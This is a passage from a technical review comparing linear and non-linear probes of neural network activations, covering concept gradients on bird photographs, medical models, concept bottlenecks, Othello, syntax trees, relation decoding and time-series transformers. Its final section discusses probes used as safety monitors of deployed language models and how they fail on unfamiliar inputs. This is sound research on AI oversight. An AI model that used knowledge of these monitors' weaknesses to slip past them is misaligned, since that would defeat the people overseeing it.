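The digit test was also easy for a flexible classifier, because each digit either always or never has a given concept in these labels. A classifier that recognises the ten digits can therefore infer their loops from the digit alone. TCAV was at a disadvantage on heartbeats because only a weighted sum lies between the probed layer and the two class scores. Every TCAV score there is therefore 0 or 1 and cannot match the frequency of a rare type of beat. Bai and colleagues left the last hidden layer out of their sine-function test because the sensitivity there is the same for every input.

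A fairer comparison would also apply the TCAR formula to the linear classifier, counting the share of each class that falls on the positive side of that classifier's flat boundary. The two sets of scores would probably be similar on ResNet-50, where the two classifiers' accuracies differ by two points.

Bai and colleagues object that TCAR depends only on the output of the concept function, not on how that function interacts with the model, so it may explain spurious correlations. This is a fair criticism of TCAR as an explanation of predictions. In Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, for example, a good caption detector would give "caption" a TCAR score near 1 for captioned cabs, although the networks mostly classified cabs by the picture. The criticism doesn't apply to the concept region itself, which may still accurately describe where the concept lies, or to the local gradient of ρ,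 which Crabbé and van der Schaar combine with the gradient of the class score.

### Concept gradients on birds

Bai and colleagues used the same bird photographs and also worked with 112 attributes. They trained three standard image classifiers to recognise the species, with accuracies between 76% and 80%. To obtain a concept function, they copied each classifier and retrained some of its later layers to predict the attributes. They computed the concept gradient from the gradients of each classifier and its retrained copy. For comparison, they fitted CAVs at the same layers.

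Each method ranked the attributes by their importance to the species score, either for a single photograph or for a whole species. Recall@30 measures how many of the attributes that the bird has, according to the labels, are among the 30 ranked highest. The published formula divides by 30, but the bird's 30 to 40 attributes then could not produce some of the reported values for longer lists, so the calculation probably divided by the number of attributes the bird has. A random ranking would then score about 0.27. These are the best results for each method:

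| Model | Concept accuracy, CAV | Concept accuracy, CG | Single photos, CAV | Single photos, CG | Species, TCAV | Species, CG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.709 | 0.791 | 0.556 | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.790 |
| ResNet50 | 0.727 | 0.793 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.592 | 0.827 |
| VGG16 | 0.703 | 0.793 | 0.525 | 0.637 | 0.628 | 0.872 |

CG leads by an average of 7.9 points for single photographs and 21.7 points for species. The first version of the paper reported a recall of about 0.98 for CG on all three models, so the size of the lead depends a good deal on how the experiment is set up.

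The accuracies are hard to interpret because a bird has only 30 to 40 of the 112 attributes. A classifier that always answers "no" would be right 64 to 73% of the time, about as often as the CAVs if the reported accuracy counts every answer equally. Schnoor and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. On Crabbé and van der Schaar's balanced test sets, where always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time, linear classifiers were 87% accurate for the same attributes on a network of the same type. The linear function therefore seems to do much better than Bai and colleagues' figures suggest, at least at the last hidden layer.

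Curvature may also explain only part of the larger gap for whole species. TCAV works best near the output, where the gradient of a species score varies little between photographs. Many TCAV scores are then close to 0 or 1, so the ranking of tied attributes is partly arbitrary. Rankings for single photographs avoid this problem because they use the size of the sensitivity and not just its sign, which would fit the smaller gap there.

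### Does a better fit cause a better explanation?

Bai and colleagues attribute CG's higher recall to its more accurate concept function. But unlike a CAV, their concept model is non-linear and starts out as a copy of the model it explains. Several of their additional experiments help separate the effects of these two differences.

In one, they gave the concept model a different architecture from the target model, the bird classifier. The two models then share no hidden layer, so the researchers computed all gradients with respect to the input pixels. Recall@30 was as follows:

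| Target model | Concept model: Inception v3 | Concept model: ResNet50 | Concept model: VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.872 | 0.535 | 0.486 |
| ResNet50 | 0.623 | 0.933 | 0.554 |
| VGG16 | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.955 |

The average is 0.92 for matching architectures and 0.56 for the others. All nine concept models are deep non-linear networks, so non-linearity alone doesn't produce a good score. Two networks can predict the same attribute from different pixels, and their gradients then have little in common. These averages are not directly comparable with the main results, which come from hidden layers.

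The choice of starting weights had a similar effect. When an Inception v3 concept model started from general image-recognition weights instead of the bird classifier's, recall@30 fell from 0.872 to 0.577 and concept accuracy fell from 0.972 to 0.916. Bai and colleagues conclude that the poorer fit caused the poorer explanation. But recall fell about as much as it did after switching architectures, so much of the drop could be because the concept model was less similar to the target model.

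In another experiment, the researchers made a ResNet50 concept model deeper by repeating one of its blocks up to four times. At the last block, concept accuracy stayed at 0.793. Recall@30 fell slightly for single photographs, from 0.627 to 0.613, and rose for species, from 0.827 to 0.857. They take this as confirmation that extra capacity doesn't help once it stops improving accuracy. The species result doesn't fully support this, since recall rose by three points without any gain in accuracy. The main results show a larger difference of the same kind, with species recall ranging from 0.790 to 0.872 across the three CG concept models even though their accuracy is practically the same.

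The choice of layer gives the clearest evidence that a more accurate concept model can give worse explanations. Retraining more layers generally made the concept model more accurate, but recall peaked at the second-to-last layer's activations. Bai and colleagues attribute this to redundant information in the earlier layers. In five repeated runs, the concept model's gradients varied more when retraining started at an earlier layer. CAVs also did better in later layers, which Bai and colleagues attribute to concepts becoming more linearly separable.

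One comparison does favour non-linearity. When only the output layer is retrained, the concept function is linear in the last hidden activations, and CG has the same form as a CAV. In the first version of the paper, Bai and colleagues reported that this was the worst setting for CG and the best one for CAVs, and that the two performed equally well there. Also retraining earlier layers improved CG's recall, even though every concept model started from the target's weights. But this changes both the shape of the concept function and the layer at which they compute the gradients. A clean test would compare a linear concept function with a non-linear one using the same layer, images and starting weights.

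Differences in scaling don't explain CG's lead, since four ways of normalising the gradients all gave a recall@30 of 0.783 for species.

Even perfect recall would not prove that CG describes the network's reasoning. The test counts every attribute a bird is labelled as having as important, whether or not the classifier uses it. All photographs of a species also share the same labels, so a concept model can predict "hooked bill" by recognising an albatross, without using the bill. Moving the activations towards "albatross" then raises both the species score and the "hooked bill" score, so CG ranks the attribute as important even if the classifier identifies albatrosses by their wings. A concept model copied from the species classifier can work this way especially easily.

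A variant of CG measures how the output changes when one concept rises and all the others stay fixed, instead of taking each concept separately. Suppose the output is x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Their effects are 1 and about 1.09 when calculated separately, but −9 and 10 when calculated jointly, because the output equals −9c₀ + 10c₁. Both answers are mathematically correct. On the bird images, the joint calculation lowered recall@30 for species from 0.783 to 0.409. The labels cannot show how the output changes when the other concepts stay fixed, so this low score doesn't make the joint calculation wrong.

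*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) includes a small test of the same issue without human importance labels. The study compares how brain scans and AlexNet, an older image classifier, represent features such as whether an object is alive. Replacing the study's linear maps with a network of 128 hidden units raised the correlation between predicted and actual features by 0.12 to 0.14 on average. Some measures of agreement between brain and network changed by as much as 0.30, but the ranking of the features stayed the same in the study's two representative cases. The test used scans from only one person, and the study doesn't present it as evidence that non-linearity is irrelevant.

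### Medical models

The most striking disagreement between CAV and CG comes from a network that predicts whether heart-attack patients will die. Bai and colleagues used the records of 1,700 patients, each with 112 measurements and items of medical history. They trained models to predict 11 complications from the same inputs, and treated these complications as concepts. Their scores here are averages over patients, so a positive score means that the complication raises the predicted risk of death on average. They compared the scores with the medical literature:

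| Complication | CG | TCAV | Medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another heart attack | 3.47 | 2.55 | the main cause of death in one group of patients |
| Chronic heart failure | 3.27 | −1.26 | about 40% die each year in severe cases |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2.29 | 1.11 | risk of death 1.5 to 1.9 times as high |
| Rupture of the heart muscle | 1.62 | 6.52 | usually fatal |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 0.51 | −0.19 | often linked to heart disease with a risk of sudden death |
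| Dressler syndrome | 0.32 | −2.85 | good prognosis |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 0.24 | −0.36 | usually not life-threatening |

CAV and CG give scores of opposite sign for four of the 11 complications. For chronic heart failure, the CAV result is clearly implausible medically, and Bai and colleagues present it as a case where CG is closer to the literature. But other rows favour CAV. TCAV ranks rupture of the heart muscle, which is usually fatal, first by a wide margin, while CG ranks it behind atrial fibrillation. CG's small positive scores for Dressler syndrome and supraventricular tachycardia are no closer to the literature than TCAV's negative ones.

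The literature also describes patients, not the network that the scores are supposed to describe. If the network had learned from its 1,700 records that chronic heart failure lowers the risk, a correct score would be negative. The study doesn't test what the network had learned, for example by changing the inputs associated with heart failure and measuring the predicted risk. The averages are also uncertain because CG divides by the squared length of the concept gradient, so a few patients with tiny gradients could dominate them.

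In other medical models, linear functions have done well. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer in a cohort of 171,942 men. Doctors grade these tumours from 1 to 5 using two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tissue looks. The network received the Gleason scores but not the grade. At the last hidden layer, concept classifiers for the five grades were 90 to 100% accurate on new patients, and the network associated higher grades with higher mortality. The researchers present this as a use of CAR, but they chose a linear kernel, so each region was one side of a flat boundary. A simple formula turns the Gleason scores into the grade, so a probe on the inputs might be nearly as accurate.

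Two reports from 2026 on models that process both images and text point the same way. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model in which single linear directions separated positive from negative examples of clinical findings in new X-rays. The report warns that this doesn't show that the model uses those findings in its answers. *MedProb* (2026) compared logistic regression with a small neural network as probes on three collections of questions about medical images:

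| Probe and measure | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, accuracy | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Neural network, accuracy | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Linear, macro-F1 | 85.9% | 82.3% |
| Neural network, macro-F1 | 81.1% | 71.3% |

The flexible probe was no more accurate than the linear one, and its macro-F1 was 5 and 11 points lower. Macro-F1 gives rare and common answers equal weight, so the flexible probe probably did worse on the rarer answers. *MedProb* concludes that the relevant clinical knowledge is largely linearly separable. A better-tuned probe might find curvature that this one small neural network missed, but these results show no sign that a linear function underfits.

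### Concept bottleneck models

The methods so far use the concept function to measure a network that is already trained, whereas a concept bottleneck model builds the function into the network. A concept encoder computes a score for each concept from the activations, and a final classifier receives only these scores. If each score measures the concept it is named after, a person can see why the model chose a class and correct any wrong scores.

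Early versions used non-linear encoders and needed images with concept labels. Many recent ones avoid the labelling by taking concept scores from a vision-language model, which rates how well an image matches a phrase such as "yellow beak". They also tend to use a linear encoder. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out a consequence. If the encoder computes c = W₁h and the classifier computes W₂c, then the class scores are

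W₂(W₁h) = (W₂W₁)h = Wh

and the whole model is a single linear classifier on the activations.

A small example shows why the choice of concepts may then make no difference. Suppose a class score should equal h₁, and the two concept scores are c₁ = h₁ + h₂ and c₂ = h₁ − h₂. The classifier can compute h₁ as 0.5c₁ + 0.5c₂. If the concept scores are replaced with two arbitrary scores, 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + h₂, it can still compute h₁ by subtracting the second from the first. In general, the classifier can recover the information required for the class scores if there are enough concept scores and they aren't redundant.

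Tapli and colleagues tested this by replacing sensible concepts with random strings of letters. Linear bottleneck models kept their accuracy of above 85% on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They were equally accurate with terms from Roman law. There were 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 activations a standard ResNet-50 provides, so the bottleneck was wider than the layer before it.

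Concept scores can still be accurate despite the collapse. If a linear encoder measures "yellow beak" accurately, the classifier's weight on that score correctly describes part of the calculation. But because of the collapse, the model's accuracy can't be used as evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

Tapli and colleagues propose an encoder with a ReLU between two linear layers. They train it to reproduce the vision-language model's scores and then train a linear classifier on its output. With this encoder, random strings reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, and results varied more between runs. The non-linear encoder also costs accuracy when the concepts are sensible. To recover some of it, they trained the final classifier to imitate a linear classifier that has direct access to the activations:

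| Images | Direct linear classifier | Non-linear bottleneck | Non-linear bottleneck with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 91.30% | 82.27% | 85.47% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 47.33% | 33.64% | 35.44% |

Imitation closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet100 and about an eighth on Places365. Tapli and colleagues note that the resulting models still need tests for leakage, which occurs when concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts' names describe.

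Tapli and colleagues also overstate the effect of the ReLU when they argue that it forces predictions to depend on the concepts. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so an encoder with pairs of opposite neurons can preserve the activations in full, and the final classifier can recover them by subtraction. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. If the activations occupy m dimensions and there are at least m random concept scores, a suitable classifier can reconstruct the activations exactly, even after a reversible non-linear function such as tanh. The drop of 25 points shows that Tapli and colleagues' encoder, as trained, did not preserve everything the classifier needed, but it doesn't show that any particular score measures the concept it is named after.

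To check the concept names directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects with known shape, colour and texture, which together define 36 classes. They fitted concept functions to examples and labels from various sources. They then measured the accuracy of the concepts and of two final classifiers, one trained on the concept scores as usual and the other a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

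| Source of examples or labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of image, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Visually different images, correct labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| The same kind of image, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| The same kind of image, labels from CLIP (a vision-language model) | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
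| The same kind of image, labels from Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, including the last, where the fixed rule scores 0.03, barely better than guessing. Random label errors did little damage because errors unrelated to the activations cancel out. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if a labelling model labels every image with water as "boat", the concept function learns to detect water. A more flexible encoder would not fix this, and might learn the wrong rule more accurately.

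For the second row, the concept function was 98% accurate on the images used to define the concepts and failed only on the images it was meant to explain. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that such failures can be predicted without concept labels for the new images. They trained a classifier to use activations to distinguish the two sets of images. The better it did this, the more accuracy the concept function lost, with a correlation above 0.9.

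Underfitting can also affect how researchers measure leakage. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines bottleneck models on the same bird photographs. It trains a linear probe to recover the species from the concept scores and subtracts the probe's accuracy from the model's own. A positive difference suggests that the model uses information from outside the scores, but it could also arise because the linear probe is too simple. According to the paper, this is unlikely because the same type of probe matches the model's accuracy when given the model's larger internal representation.

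This makes underfitting less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, a class might be present when exactly one of two concepts is present, while the larger representation also stores the class directly. A linear probe would then succeed on the larger representation but fail on the two concept scores, even though those scores fully determine the class. Training a small non-linear probe on the concept scores would show whether the linear probe underfits.

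## Linear and non-linear probes compared on language, vision-language and game models

On several of the image and medical networks, non-linear probes beat linear ones by a few points at most. Researchers have found much larger gaps in models of language, games and time series. The best-known of these gaps disappeared when a second group changed the label, so a linear probe's low accuracy may mean that the analyst tested for a concept the network did not have to store for its task.

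### Black and white, mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per layer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as "C5, D6", and learned to predict the next move. Its training data included no rules or description of the board, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

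They then tested whether the activations contained the position on the board. For each square, a probe had to answer "black", "white" or "empty". They compared a linear probe with a small neural network that had one hidden layer:

| Network probed | Linear probe, lowest error at any layer | Non-linear probe, lowest error at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
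| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |

On the untrained network, the non-linear probe did barely better than the linear one, so the probe alone could not compute the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

The best linear probe was right on 79.6% of squares, but it probably detected which squares were occupied and almost nothing about the colour of the discs. About 53% of the squares in these games are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on 53 + 23.5 = 76.5% of squares.

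Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. The network has to predict moves for black and white in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once "my discs" and "your discs" replace the colours. They therefore labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Accuracy varied by layer as follows:

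| Probe | Labels | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The mathematics is that of the concept h₁h₂, which has no linear part. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

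colour = m·t

Any weight on m that gives the right colour when black is to move gives the wrong colour when white is to move, but a hidden layer with a few ReLUs can combine m and t to give the right colour in both cases.

Testing the probe on an untrained network could not have revealed that the probe was doing this last step. The untrained network's activations don't contain m in a usable form, so the flexible probe could not combine it with t. The control ruled out a probe that computes the whole board, but the probe could still have computed the colour from two quantities that the trained network had stored linearly.

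Disc colour is even linear on part of the data. In positions where black is to move, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for colour must do as well as one for ownership. The same holds when white is to move. The linear probe for colour fails only when the data mix the two kinds of position. This illustrates why Lee and colleagues want every claim of linearity to specify the data distribution.

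*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the finding on a newly trained eight-layer network. With the new labels, a linear probe also succeeded on a single-layer network.

Both groups also checked that the network uses what their probes found. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe's output changed to a disc of the other colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations and got 0.10 errors, so the non-linear probe gave no better control over the network than a linear direction.

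The network probably doesn't rely only on its board representation to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that simpler calculations suffice once few squares are empty. Changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves as it should.

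### When a new label is legitimate

The Othello case shows that a curved boundary can result from a badly chosen label. But an analyst who may choose the label after looking at the activations can explain away every curved boundary this way, and so can never find a non-linear concept. For any direction w in activation space, the analyst can define a concept as "w·h is above zero", and a linear function fits this concept perfectly, whatever the network has learned.

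The labels "mine" and "yours" withstand this objection for several reasons. Anyone can work them out from the rules and the list of moves, without looking at the network. They also fit the task better than colours do, because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Together with whose turn it is, they determine the colour, so they lose none of the information in the colour labels, including the part that was hard to fit. The interventions also confirm that the predicted moves depend on them.

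This leaves open which concept is "right" in general. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron containing the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or, because Newton's law divides by the squared distance, a linear representation of the quantity the calculation needs. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

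The choice matters much more in the Othello example than in the distance example. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear function of squared distance still accounts for 94% of the variation in distance, because the two rise together. If each player is to move half the time and discs of either colour are equally common, a linear function of ownership accounts for none of the variation in colour. Relabelling made the Othello probe work because the relation between colour and the activations reversed from one move to the next.

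The choice of labels also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Someone studying how the network computes moves should switch to "mine" and "yours". Someone who needs the colour of the discs still needs a non-linear concept function, and a CAV for "black" fitted to all positions would be little help in finding out how colour affects a move. A simple solution in this case is to read ownership with a linear probe, take the turn from the game record, and multiply the two. A doctor who wants to know whether a network detects a disease can't replace the disease with a more convenient label, but may be able to build a concept function from linear readings in the same way.

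### Distances in a syntax tree

Language researchers had already compared linear and non-linear functions for grammar. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. In "The dog chased the cat", "dog" and "cat" both attach to "chased", and each "the" attaches to its noun. The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "dog" and "cat" are 2 apart and the two articles are 4 apart.

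Hewitt and Manning's structural probe of 2019 looks for these distances in a language model's activations. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) gives the formula as

d(hᵢ, hⱼ) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for two words and B is a matrix to fit. Training chooses B so that the square of d comes as close as possible to the number of links.

Squaring the distance makes an exact fit possible for any tree. Each link can have its own dimension, with a word's coordinate set to 1 for every link between it and the top of the tree, and 0 for the others. In the order chased–dog, dog–The, chased–cat, cat–the, the first article is at (1, 1, 0, 0) and the second at (0, 0, 1, 1). They differ by 1 in four coordinates, so their squared distance is 4, the number of links between them. If the model stores something like these coordinates along some set of directions,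 B can extract them.

This probe is linear in a looser sense than a linear concept function. It transforms the activations linearly, but the squared distance it computes is a quadratic function of them. According to Lee and colleagues, Hewitt and Manning kept the transformation linear to stop the probe from learning to parse sentences itself.

White and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the linear comparison with kernels, including the bell-shaped similarity exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), also called the RBF kernel. In their experiments on BERT, the RBF kernel predicted syntax better than the linear probe in every language they tried. They suggest a reason in the way BERT itself works. Expanding the square gives

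exp(−γ‖a − b‖²) = exp(2γ a·b) · exp(−γ‖a‖²) · exp(−γ‖b‖²)

For vectors of equal length, the last two factors are constants, so the kernel is proportional to the exponential of a dot product. BERT's attention layers also use the exponential of a dot product to weight how much one word contributes to another's representation. Information about syntax may well therefore have a form that suits the kernel.

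White and colleagues point out that the kernel adds no parameters, so by that measure the probe is no more complex. But parameter count is a poor measure of capacity, since the function sin(ax), which has a single parameter, can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of suitably placed points. Telling whether the kernel found structure that the linear probe missed or did some of the parsing itself would require a comparison with control tasks.

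The linear version also does well on a BERT model trained on many languages, where one might expect it to struggle. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes work by Chi and co-authors in which a single linear probe recovered distances in the syntax trees of all the languages they examined. The improvement from the kernel is therefore evidence that some of the syntax may be non-linear, but it doesn't show that a linear function misses most of it.

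### Countries, capitals and chief executives

A fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" links a subject to an object through a relation. One can ask whether a language model gets from one to the other by a linear step. Let s be the model's activations for the subject at a middle layer, and o the activations at the last layer just before it produces the answer. A linear relation then means that one matrix W and one vector b work for every subject:

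o ≈ Ws + b

Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, fitted such maps for many relations and scored each map by its faithfulness, or how often it leads to the right answer. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure, which applies the map to the subject's vector, passes the result to the model's output layer, and checks whether the top token is correct.

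A linear map worked well for countries and their capitals, but not for companies and their chief executives. No method that Hernandez and colleagues tried for fitting a linear map to the chief executive relation exceeded 6% faithfulness, although the model, GPT-J, correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. They take this as a sign that the model uses a more complicated, non-linear procedure.

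That is the most likely explanation, but not the only one. The answer must be recoverable from the model's activations, because the model produces it. But the model may draw on activations at other words in the prompt, or look up the name at a later layer than the one s comes from. Hernandez and colleagues compared only linear approximations, and a non-linear map from the same s would have to succeed to show that the function's non-linearity caused the failure. Having too few examples could also contribute, since W has almost 17 million entries in GPT-J. However, the linear approximation worked for capitals, even though there are fewer than 200 countries.

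Faithfulness scores can also be misleadingly high. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) notes that they rise if the model and the linear map both keep giving the same default answer. If most answers to a question begin with the same token, a map that ignores the subject and always returns that token scores well. The paper therefore also measures linearity directly in activation space, using cosines. Across relations, this measure correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90 in four language models, so the division between linear and non-linear relations doesn't depend much on which score is used.

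Merullo and co-authors found that GPT-J and OLMo 7B are more likely to represent a relation linearly when its paired terms often occur together in the training text. If frequency is the cause, a linear map will perform better on famous countries and firms than on obscure ones, which limits how far results from famous examples generalise. An analyst could also use frequency to guess in advance which relations need a more flexible function, even without knowing why frequency and linearity are linked.

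### Time series: the information is there before the network has done anything

The largest gaps between linear and non-linear probes in the 2026 studies come from transformers that forecast time series, such as electricity use or traffic. In one standard design, PatchTST, each token is a segment of 16 consecutive measurements. The network's first step, the embedding, multiplies these 16 numbers by a matrix and adds a vector for the segment's position. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026) probed this embedding and the layers after it for properties of the segment.

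Their three main properties were the variance of the values, the average squared step from one value to the next, and spectral entropy, which is low for a clean oscillation and high for noise. Each label was one of four equally common levels, so chance is 25%. The non-linear probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and both probes had the same training examples, learning rate and number of steps. These are the results on one data set of measurements from electricity transformers:

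| Property | Non-linear probe, embedding | Linear probe, embedding | Linear probe, after attention | Linear probe, after feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 99.0% | 38.7% | 49.2% | 83.8% |
| Average squared step | 98.6% | 41.5% | 55.7% | 66.2% |
| Spectral entropy | 98.5% | 30.2% | 47.1% | 80.1% |

The linear probe is bound to predict variance poorly at the embedding. Reversing the sign of every value in a segment leaves its variance unchanged but flips the sign of any weighted sum of the values, just as h changes sign in the h² example while h² does not. Whether the segment rises or falls depends only on its last value minus its first, which is a weighted sum, and the linear probe scored 99.6% on this property at the embedding.

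The embedding keeps all 16 values, so the non-linear probe can recover them and calculate the variance itself. Its 99% result is therefore not evidence of what the network has learned, and the probe would presumably do as well on the raw data. The linear probe's result is more useful here because it shows that the network's first feed-forward layer converts the variance into a form that a weighted sum can recover.

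Kim and Kim also defend the linear probe by pointing out that PatchTST produces its forecast with a linear output layer, which can only use linear functions of the activations. This argument is reasonable for the last layer, but it doesn't prove that the forecast uses the variance. Their attempt to test this by erasing single properties was inconclusive.

The linear probe doesn't always catch up with the non-linear one. On another data set from electricity transformers, the first feed-forward layer raised the linear probe's accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, from below 40%, while the non-linear probe scored 91 to 96% at the embedding. The researchers report the best test accuracy reached during training, which inflates both probes' scores, but probably by only a point or so, because the same procedure gave at most 26.4% for random labels.

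### Spatial relations: a flexible probe finds little more

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, tested whether models that link images and text represent spatial relations. They wrote captions from lists of objects in photographs, usually with five sentences per caption, such as "A cup is on a table". They trained a probe to predict one of 16 relations from the activations summarising the whole caption. Then they changed the relation in one sentence, for example from "on" to "beneath", and counted how often the probe predicted the new relation.

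This is a stricter test than accuracy on new captions of the same kind. A probe can often guess "on" from the words "cup" and "table", but after the change that guess is wrong. The non-linear probe had two hidden layers with 256 and 128 units. The scores for the text part of the model CLIP are in percentage points above chance, which is about 6%:

| Input to the probe | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
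|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 4.5 | 21.4 |
| Layer 4 | 11.1 | 17.7 |
| Layer 8 | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| Layer 10 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Layer 12 (last) | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Counts of the words in the caption | 35.9 | 21.8 |

At the last layer, which other systems use as the meaning of the caption, the flexible probe got five more of the 242 captions right than the linear probe. A linear probe on word counts did several times better than either. A linear probe on the activations of the relation word itself identified the relation almost perfectly, so the model does encode the relation, but that information doesn't reach the last layer's summary of the caption.

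In the early layers, however, the results depend on the probe. Judging by linear probes alone, the summary never seems to have contained much information about the relation. The flexible probe recovers a fair amount at layer 2 and steadily less in later layers.

In the last row of the table, word counts, the flexible probe did 14 points worse than the linear probe, probably because 1,196 training captions are too few for a network of that size. Its low score at the last layer, 8.6 points, is therefore only a lower limit on what a non-linear function could recover. Garg and Shani consider a hidden non-linear code unlikely, but don't rule it out. Crowding explains part of the loss, since the linear score at the last layer rose to 48.7 points when they cut each caption down to the changed sentence.

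### Viewpoint rotation: higher accuracy, same conclusions

In the third comparison, the non-linear probes were more accurate throughout, but they did not change the researchers' conclusions. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models a text about someone who turns left or right on the spot several times and sees an object after each turn. The models had to name the object in view at the end. People solved these puzzles without error, while most models did poorly.

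Linear probes read the direction and angle of the latest turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, which is unsurprising because the text states both. They were less accurate at reading which of four directions the person faced after the turn. In the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this accuracy rose until layer 20 and then fell. It was higher overall than in LLaMA2-7B, a text-only model that also did worse on the puzzles.

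The researchers then tried small neural networks as probes. Accuracy rose for both models, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed ahead, and its accuracy rose and fell at the same layers as before. They kept the linear probes for their main results and did not report the size of the increase.

This is a sensible choice for comparing models or layers, but it is less convincing as support for the claim that the models struggle to represent the direction the person is facing. That direction is the sum of all the turns, modulo 360 degrees. If the person makes two turns of either 0 or 180 degrees, they end up facing backwards when exactly one turn is 180 degrees, which is exclusive-or. A linear probe could therefore fail on activations that record every turn, while a non-linear probe could succeed by adding up the turns itself. Without the size of the increase, one can't judge how much the models' apparent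 weakness depends on the choice of probe.

### Where linear probes lose much and where they lose little

Linear probes lose the most performance when the concept is a product or square of quantities that the layer stores linearly. The colour of an Othello disc is ownership times turn, and the variance of a segment comes from the squares of its values. In both cases, a linear probe predicts the underlying quantities almost perfectly but predicts their combination poorly.

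To test for such a case without a large neural network, an analyst can fit linear probes for the likely ingredients, multiply their outputs together, and give the products to a second linear probe. For Othello, this takes one product per square. If the second probe closes the gap, the analyst also learns what makes up the curved boundary, which a general-purpose flexible probe doesn't reveal.

Linear probes are almost as accurate as non-linear ones when the text states the concept directly, as with the angle of a turn, or when the network must represent the concept in a form that its next step can use, as with the ownership of discs. The gap is also small when the activations retain little information about the concept, as in CLIP's last layer, so a small gap suggests that the concept is encoded linearly only if the linear probe is itself accurate.

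## Linear and non-linear probes as monitors of AI models

Companies that run language models use probes as monitors to flag harmful requests or dishonest answers while the model is in use. Probes add little computation because the model already produces the activations. A monitor has to be accurate on inputs unlike its training data, even if it doesn't show how the network represents a concept. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes tests on unfamiliar inputs over accuracy on familiar data, citing truthfulness probes that failed on negated sentences.

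A more flexible probe can perform worse on unfamiliar data. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a linear probe and a neural-network probe with 64 hidden units can tell if an answer came from the prompt or from the model's training. On a test with decoy answers, the linear probe stayed well above chance, while the neural-network probe fell almost to chance, probably because it had learned to rely on repeated names.

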